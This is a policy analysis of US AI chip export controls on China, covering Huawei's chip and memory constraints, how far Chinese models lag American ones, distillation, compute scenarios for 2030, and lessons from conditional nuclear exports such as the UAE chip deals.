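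In September 2026 Huawei brought its AI chip plans forward. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version is three quarters early, though Huawei admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. In the longer term, Huawei plans to make up for its lack of EUV lithography by stacking layers of circuitry, and to do so in an AI chip in 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

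David Feith, who argues for tight controls in a paper for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says they are a large part of why China's chips are falling further behind. The controls are indeed why SMIC is stuck with older machines. But the gap is also widening because Nvidia's chips keep improving, which would have happened without any controls on China.

### The missing memory

For now, Huawei's output depends more on memory than on SMIC. In September 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's needs. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

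Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can mass-produce. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM, either stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative but expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in the amount of usable memory by its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory:

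2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

The first number falls steeply because the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding its HBM production. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. The second number rises because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only about 11% as much.

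Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. Supporters of controls can cite the gap with Nvidia, while opponents can cite Huawei's growth.

CXMT's expansion is about the best evidence that controls create Chinese competitors, because Chinese chipmakers bought foreign HBM while they could. It isn't conclusive, since the worldwide memory shortage would have given CXMT a reason to expand anyway. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* listed among the core assumptions of American policy in early 2025 that controls would throttle Chinese chip production. So far the controls have limited the quality of Chinese chips much more clearly than the number produced, which nearly doubled in 2026.

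### How many months behind?

Analysts often measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, by looking up when an American model first reached the level a Chinese model has just reached. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this for the American government with a range of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. Its latest results are in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

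| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, on Epoch AI's general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026, on Epoch AI's general index | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier in April 2026, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in July 2026, on AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |

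Some of the spread comes from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

How Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, compares with leading American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but Fable 5 on only 12.

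A week later CAISI and AISI tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit software flaws. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI warned that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

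Moonshot improved quickly. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on three of AISI's new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June. The lag was therefore about four months, or five if measured to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. On a broader index, K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points in December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

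In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) said the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as chip controls took effect. It has not widened on AISI's measure. The lag of open-weight models shrank from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026 and has roughly held since. A defender of the prediction could say that Washington loosened the controls soon after it was made. A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in ability, as in the earlier example of two rivals.

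### Learning from American models

Chinese models may be closer to the frontier than China's chips would suggest because of distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, which chip controls do not prevent. Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already run the experiments that made those answers good.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

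Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The news site The Decoder argued that Kimi K3's poor cyber results supported the charge. One possible reason is that Anthropic's safeguards block many questions about hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about it. But Moonshot's next model did well on AISI's cyber tests three months later. Either Moonshot found another way to teach its models these skills, or Kimi K3's poor results were weak evidence of copying.

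Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the progress comes from distillation. It can't explain all of it, because a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, needs a great deal of general training before it can learn much from another model's answers. American officials have reason to emphasise copying, because that makes their chip controls look more effective, and Chinese companies have reason to emphasise their own ingenuity.

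If distillation matters as much as US officials say, the gap between American and Chinese models understates how much the chip shortage has held China back. Chinese developers would also depend on American developers to keep producing better models, because they can distill only models that already exist.

### China without the controls

The United States imposed its first AI chip controls less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American companies then began spending enormous sums on data centres. Chinese companies spent much less, and it is hard to tell whether this was because of the controls, a lack of money, or a lack of customers willing to pay for AI.

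The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to separate these causes by looking at prices. It tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Taken together, these figures imply that Chinese companies bought

1/4 × 1/1.6 ≈ 1/6.4

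as much compute as American ones. Without controls they would have bought a quarter as much for the same money, so most of the gap would have remained.

Black-market prices are a rough check on the 60% figure. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that much if legal alternatives were nearly as good.

The price method probably understates the effect of controls, because it assumes they do not change how much China spends. A company that cannot legally buy the chips it wants may spend less, and investors may avoid a developer whose supply is uncertain. Controls could also have raised spending if they prompted Beijing to subsidise AI that it would not otherwise have supported.

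The earlier formula for the delay caused by a compute shortage, t = ln m / ln g, converts these figures into time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, having 1.6 times less compute puts a developer about five months behind, and having 6.4 times less puts it about 20 months behind. Chinese models are four to eight months behind on most tests, so their developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways. They may distill American models, put a larger share of their compute into a few important training runs, or be good at finding efficient methods.

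It is unclear whether controls have helped or hurt Huawei. Its Ascend 910C contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so without controls Huawei could probably have made better chips. But Chinese developers could also have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, so fewer of them would have tolerated Huawei's software and become its customers.

### Two scenarios for 2030

In a December 2026 note, Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under each of two possible policies.

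In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through big American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and then falls. In the strict scenario, Washington cancels the H200 licences and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access, which raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. Both scenarios assume the government closes smuggling routes and ends unregulated renting. The outcome in 2030 depends on how fast China expands its chip production.

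| Policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 17 | 5 |

In every column, the strict policy gives the United States a larger lead. But on the trade view, the policy affects which column turns out to be right, because cutting China off makes its chipmakers grow faster. In the case most favourable to that argument, the transactional policy keeps Chinese production low and the strict policy makes it boom, so the United States has a ratio of 5 in 2030 either way. Even then, the strict policy would have given the United States a much bigger lead in 2027, while the transactional policy would have brought in more revenue.

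Although both figures are five, China's compute would be less secure under the transactional policy, because much of it would sit in data centres run by American companies, and Washington could cut off access. Under the strict policy with a Chinese boom, most of it would come from Chinese factories.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the balance of influence in the White House keeps shifting. In that case, Beijing would keep building its own industry, and the United States would get neither the full lead nor the full revenue.

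The ratio compares all the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. These totals can overlap because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. National totals are also a poor guide to individual companies. Parrack's estimate for a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart, mentioned earlier, was only 3.5 to 1.

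The US lead in compute can also shrink as a ratio while growing in absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 70 units of compute in 2027 and China has 10, and that by 2030 they have 500 and 100. The ratio has fallen from 7 to 5, but the difference has grown from 60 to 400, and China has ten times as much compute. The ratio matters for a race, but China's total matters more if the worry is that it could develop a particular dangerous capability.

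Compute is only one layer of the competition. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud services, level with China in models and behind it in energy. The ratio also doesn't account for whose models the chips are running. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that some American-owned data centres run Chinese ones.

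### Is a delay worth the cost?

Wessner (2026) concludes in a CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends pairing narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

The best argument for strict controls is that even if they only delay China, the delay could be enough. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that the first country to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain a decisive advantage, and that controls would have the most effect if Washington tightened them immediately. If that is right, the United States only needs to stay ahead during the years when powerful AI arrives. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a similar strategy for being first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual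 work as well as people can. Controls would restrict China's chip supply while American investment widened the absolute gap in compute.

The choice between these positions therefore depends mainly on timing. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, so Nvidia's lead would probably last several years past Anthropic's date. If AI instead changes the balance of power gradually until 2045, China will have had time to build its own supply chain, and the United States will have lost many years of sales.

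A three- or four-year lead over China in chips has so far produced a lead of only months in models. The case for delaying China depends on those months being enough time to do something important. Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned move to safer encryption might qualify. The slowdown Amodei proposes would quickly use up a lead of that size.

### China's plans before 2022

China's drive to make its own chips began before the export controls, though proponents of the trade view blame the controls for it. The Chinese government published its National Integrated Circuit Plan in 2014, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. It backed the plan with an initial $26.1 billion fund and aimed to lead every part of the chip industry by 2030. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, four years before the controls, and that software now helps the company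 survive them.

Chinese developers mostly ignored the government's plan for chip self-reliance. Epoch AI found that they had trained more than 90% of 130 notable language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The controls gave private companies their own reason to want the self-reliance their government already sought. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which is real growth but less than Nvidia spent on research two years earlier.

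Beijing has also restricted imports of American chips that Washington was willing to sell, first the H20 and then the H200. Supporters of controls can fairly conclude that selling more chips would not have stopped China's push for self-reliance, but supporters of the trade view can answer that Beijing was reacting to three years of repeated changes in what Washington would sell. Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so they seem less committed to self-reliance than their government.

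## Can AI be exported under conditions, as civil nuclear technology is?

Nuclear technology is an export good as well as a weapon. Since the 1950s companies have sold reactors and fuel abroad on terms meant to stop buyers from making bombs. If similar terms worked for AI, a government could sell it widely and still keep some control. In July 2026 a single Commerce Department regulation, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), made it easier to send the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both equipment for nuclear power stations and advanced AI chips.

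### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share materials and knowledge for electricity, medicine and farming under the supervision of an international agency. A 1954 law let American companies export reactors once the US government had signed an agreement with the buyer's government, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

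The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate about disarmament.

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate

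missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180 and ends with 510, then 10 kg is missing. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so the operator would have to explain the loss. In a large plant, measurement errors alone can be that big, which is why inspectors also use seals and cameras. The agency can't punish violations, but its board can refer them to the UN Security Council.

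In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Both sellers had accepted only a promise of peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on common conditions so that a buyer could not go to the least demanding seller.

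American bilateral agreements go further. A buyer normally needs US consent to pass on American equipment or to extract plutonium from American fuel, and the United States can demand its goods back if the buyer tests a nuclear weapon. In 2009 the UAE accepted the strictest version, which American officials called the "gold standard", and gave up uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction. A South Korean consortium then won the contract to build the UAE's reactors. Saudi Arabia refused the same terms for years.

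### Where the bargain held and where it leaked

Buyers kept the bargain most reliably when they also needed the seller for other things. In 1976 South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium plant after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor. Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988 under American pressure. Both relied on American military support, so the nuclear trade was only one source of Washington's influence.

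Inspections worked less well against governments that hid their activities. Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, which the inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

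The United States also lost business because of its conditions. It had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but a 1978 US law required buyers like India to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, and France took over the supply a few years later. Earlier, in 1974, the United States had stopped accepting new orders for enriched fuel because its plants were fully booked, and foreign customers turned to Europe and the Soviet Union. The customers had not broken their contracts in either case.

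### What a seller of AI could inspect and withdraw

Most proposals for conditional AI exports have a rough nuclear counterpart.

| AI proposal | Nuclear counterpart | What someone would inspect | What the seller could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of countries | The treaty's separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states | Who owns the buyer, and how many chips it has | Future chips |
| Security standards for data centres | IAEA safeguards and guards at nuclear sites | Staff, networks, chip serial numbers | Approval for more chips |
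| Renting compute | Fuel supply | Hours used and size of jobs | The service, at once |
| Customer checks | Consent before a buyer passes equipment on | Customers' ownership and payments | A customer's account |
| Export packages with safeguards | An American bilateral agreement plus a reactor contract | All of the above | Loans, quick licences and any service Americans run |

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so its supplier keeps some influence, whereas an AI chip needs only electricity. A seller that discovers a breach can refuse to send more chips, but those already installed will keep working for years. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, says that stopping chip exports takes a few years to have an effect, while a cloud company can cut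 off a customer immediately. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, asks whether it could do so without knowing which accounts were Chinese. Controlling access by renting out computing power therefore depends on good customer checks.

IFP proposes the most detailed conditions. Exporters would submit security plans, certify what the chips are for, keep them at an approved site, record where they are, and report any change of ownership. American officials could inspect the site and its records at any time. In countries with a history of smuggling, IFP would consider requiring chips that can confirm their own location. Small shipments would face few restrictions.

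Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one has a serial number, but checking what they are used for is harder. Suppose a data centre has 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which gives it 25.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If customers' bills account for 20 million hours and the chips were idle for 4 million, then 1.2 million are unexplained. At 40% of full speed, those hours would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ training operations, or 4% of the 10²⁶ threshold. An auditor could catch a large secret training run this way, but would miss a customer that called itself a bank and was training a model for someone else, because its hours would be billed as normal.

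Three groups want to attach such conditions to the promotion of AI exports. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* calls for "strategic promotion", in which the US government pays for computing infrastructure and training in important countries and enforces security standards there. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) would match each company's safeguards to its role in the AI stack. IFP wants officials to speed up licences for exporters who meet its conditions, so that good security helps them sell faster.

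CNAS also argues that the chip controls on China help American exporters, because they leave China few chips to sell abroad. Selling H200s to China would free more Chinese chips for export. This is a good answer to the claim that every control reduces sales, though the argument holds only while China is short of chips.

### Chips for Abu Dhabi

The UAE deal shows how conditions can change as a sale proceeds. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated that it could power up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (The National, 2025). Unnamed sources described a preliminary agreement for 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which the Emirati company G42 would get 100,000 (Malay Mail, 2025). The first part of the campus is a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE. Its backers planned to have 200 megawatts of it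 ready in 2026, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (Al Otaiba, 2025).

In return, the UAE promised to reserve the campus's compute for big American cloud companies and other approved providers, with checks on their customers, according to the Commerce Department. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes a White House statement that the UAE would also help pay for American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own and bring its security rules closer to Washington's.

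The first licences covered only chips that American companies would operate in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

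By total processing performance, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the withdrawn Biden framework would normally have allowed the whole country. They could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days if they all worked on one model. But 35,000 is only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in G42's draft deal. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced on the day of its approval that it wanted 600,000 chips.

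In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. The new rule doesn't cap the number of chips or spell out security standards for data centres. It lists who may receive the chips, and every end user must also be on the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then, a deadline that does not apply to the UAE's armed forces.

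The ownership condition is odd if the aim is to export AI. It addresses the risk of trusting a foreign company by making the company American. The UAE would then lose much of the independence it wanted from having its own AI company. In September, G42 was in early talks about bringing in an American majority shareholder or creating a new American entity, but had not decided anything, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

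Officials had argued about G42's licences partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the new rule leaves no room for that debate within the administration. November's restrictions on renting to Chinese companies apply to data centres everywhere. Commerce can also still remove G42 from the list, but that would happen after chips had been shipped, whereas a licence review happens beforehand.

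It is also unclear whether Washington would punish a breach. Freifeld quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who says the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. The Commerce Department gives other reasons for favouring the UAE, including its help against Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. All of these would make it harder for Washington to cut the country off.

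G42 has also become a supplier. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that G42 agreed to install a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. Under a nuclear agreement, a buyer would need American consent to transfer equipment to another country. IFP's ban on moving chips from their approved site would likewise restrict transfers of AI chips, and would also stop a trusted customer from helping to spread American technology.

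### What the buyers want

The UAE presents the conditions as an achievement. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard", the same phrase American officials used for the 2009 nuclear agreement. The UAE gave up the two technologies that could lead to a bomb under that agreement, but it has given up nothing comparable in AI, and its university still trains its own models. When Washington approved the chips for G42, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) said the decision "reflects the confidence that underpins our collaboration".

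Approval took a long time. Winter-Levy wrote in 2024 that G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, but its partner Microsoft was still waiting for licences. Emirati sources told him that China was citing the delay as proof of American arrogance. An industry source warned him that fixed chip allowances would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusts each country.

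Many governments also want control over the systems they depend on. IFP quotes Michael Kratsios telling Asian and Pacific governments in August 2025 that they were right to demand "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". Ten months later, the June order left allied countries without Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands said access to frontier models was now "critical infrastructure". Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions. Chandler (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* that Washington was unlikely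 to grant Britain's request and had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the EU without committing to it. Europe's federation of games developers went furthest, saying that the United States was no longer a reliable digital partner, according to *EGDF Calls on EU to Take Action* (Steininger, 2026).

Some Americans drew the same conclusion. Dean Ball, who had drafted the order behind the export programme, told Axios that officials no longer cared about the programme's strategy (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). The White House said it was balancing innovation and security. American companies do not seem to have been put off, since they filed 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, when the models were still unavailable. But the applicants were sellers, not the buyers who had lost service.

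### Does every condition cost a sale?

Suppose that an American model is worth v more a year to a foreign ministry than a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. Let q be the chance of a sudden cut-off in any year, and D the damage that this would do. The ministry should choose the American model if

(1 − q) × v > q × D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 10. For a tax system, where D might be 100, the ministry should accept a cut-off risk q of up to 9%. For an assistant that drafts letters, where D might be 5, it should accept up to 67%. If the June order raised the ministry's estimate of q from 2% to 10%, it would keep the assistant and move the tax system to the Chinese model. The example suggests that Washington, by being unpredictable, will lose the government systems that Kratsios most wants to win long before it loses ordinary customers.

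They also show why leverage and sales conflict. The damage D that makes a threat to cut off service effective also makes a buyer reluctant to depend on the service. The seller can ease the conflict by making q predictable. A country that bought reactors usually knew which acts would end the supply and could avoid them, although India's experience shows that the rules could change. Anthropic's foreign customers had broken no rule before the June 2026 cut-off and could have done nothing to prevent it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that American officials already test frontier models but have published no standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

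Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that clear conditions can even attract customers, because written security standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. This is plausible for a buyer who wants to know what it must do to get chips. But the UAE's terms changed substantially between May 2025 and July 2026, and Hancock reports that some members of Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

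Washington can probably demand audits and location checks without losing many customers while Huawei can barely supply China, because a buyer of thousands of advanced chips has few other places to go. IFP found a Huawei and iFlytek system, with 16 chips in each machine, advertised for sale in nearly 70 countries. One machine for each of 70 countries would come to 1,120 chips, about 3% of G42's 2025 allowance. Requiring American ownership or operation would give Washington more control, but would leave buyers with less of the independence they want.

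Washington has much less bargaining power over models, because anyone can download a Chinese one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, though not what Mythos 5 did. Strict conditions on an ordinary model therefore drive customers away and do little to limit access to its abilities. Conditions can still have some effect when a model has abilities that no open-weight model has, as Mythos 5 did in June, at least until others catch up.

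### An agreement between sellers

Nuclear suppliers dealt with this problem by agreeing on common conditions, and the Soviet Union took part even during the Cold War. Mallaby proposes something similar for AI. The United States and China would supply AI to every country that wanted it, provided nobody released dangerous open-weight models. He argues that other countries would have to accept this condition because only those two could build a complete AI industry.

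McGuire agrees that open-weight models are a danger and that neither government wants a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons. But he doubts that Beijing would keep its side of a wider bargain, and notes that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. He thinks the two countries could still cooperate on narrow safety matters, as Washington and Moscow quietly did on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States would not have to sell China its best chips to do so.

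China also has a commercial reason to refuse. It is short of chips, and open-weight models are the part of its AI industry that foreigners can adopt most easily. The Soviet Union gave up much less when it agreed to restrict nuclear exports, because it did not much want its customers to get the bomb.
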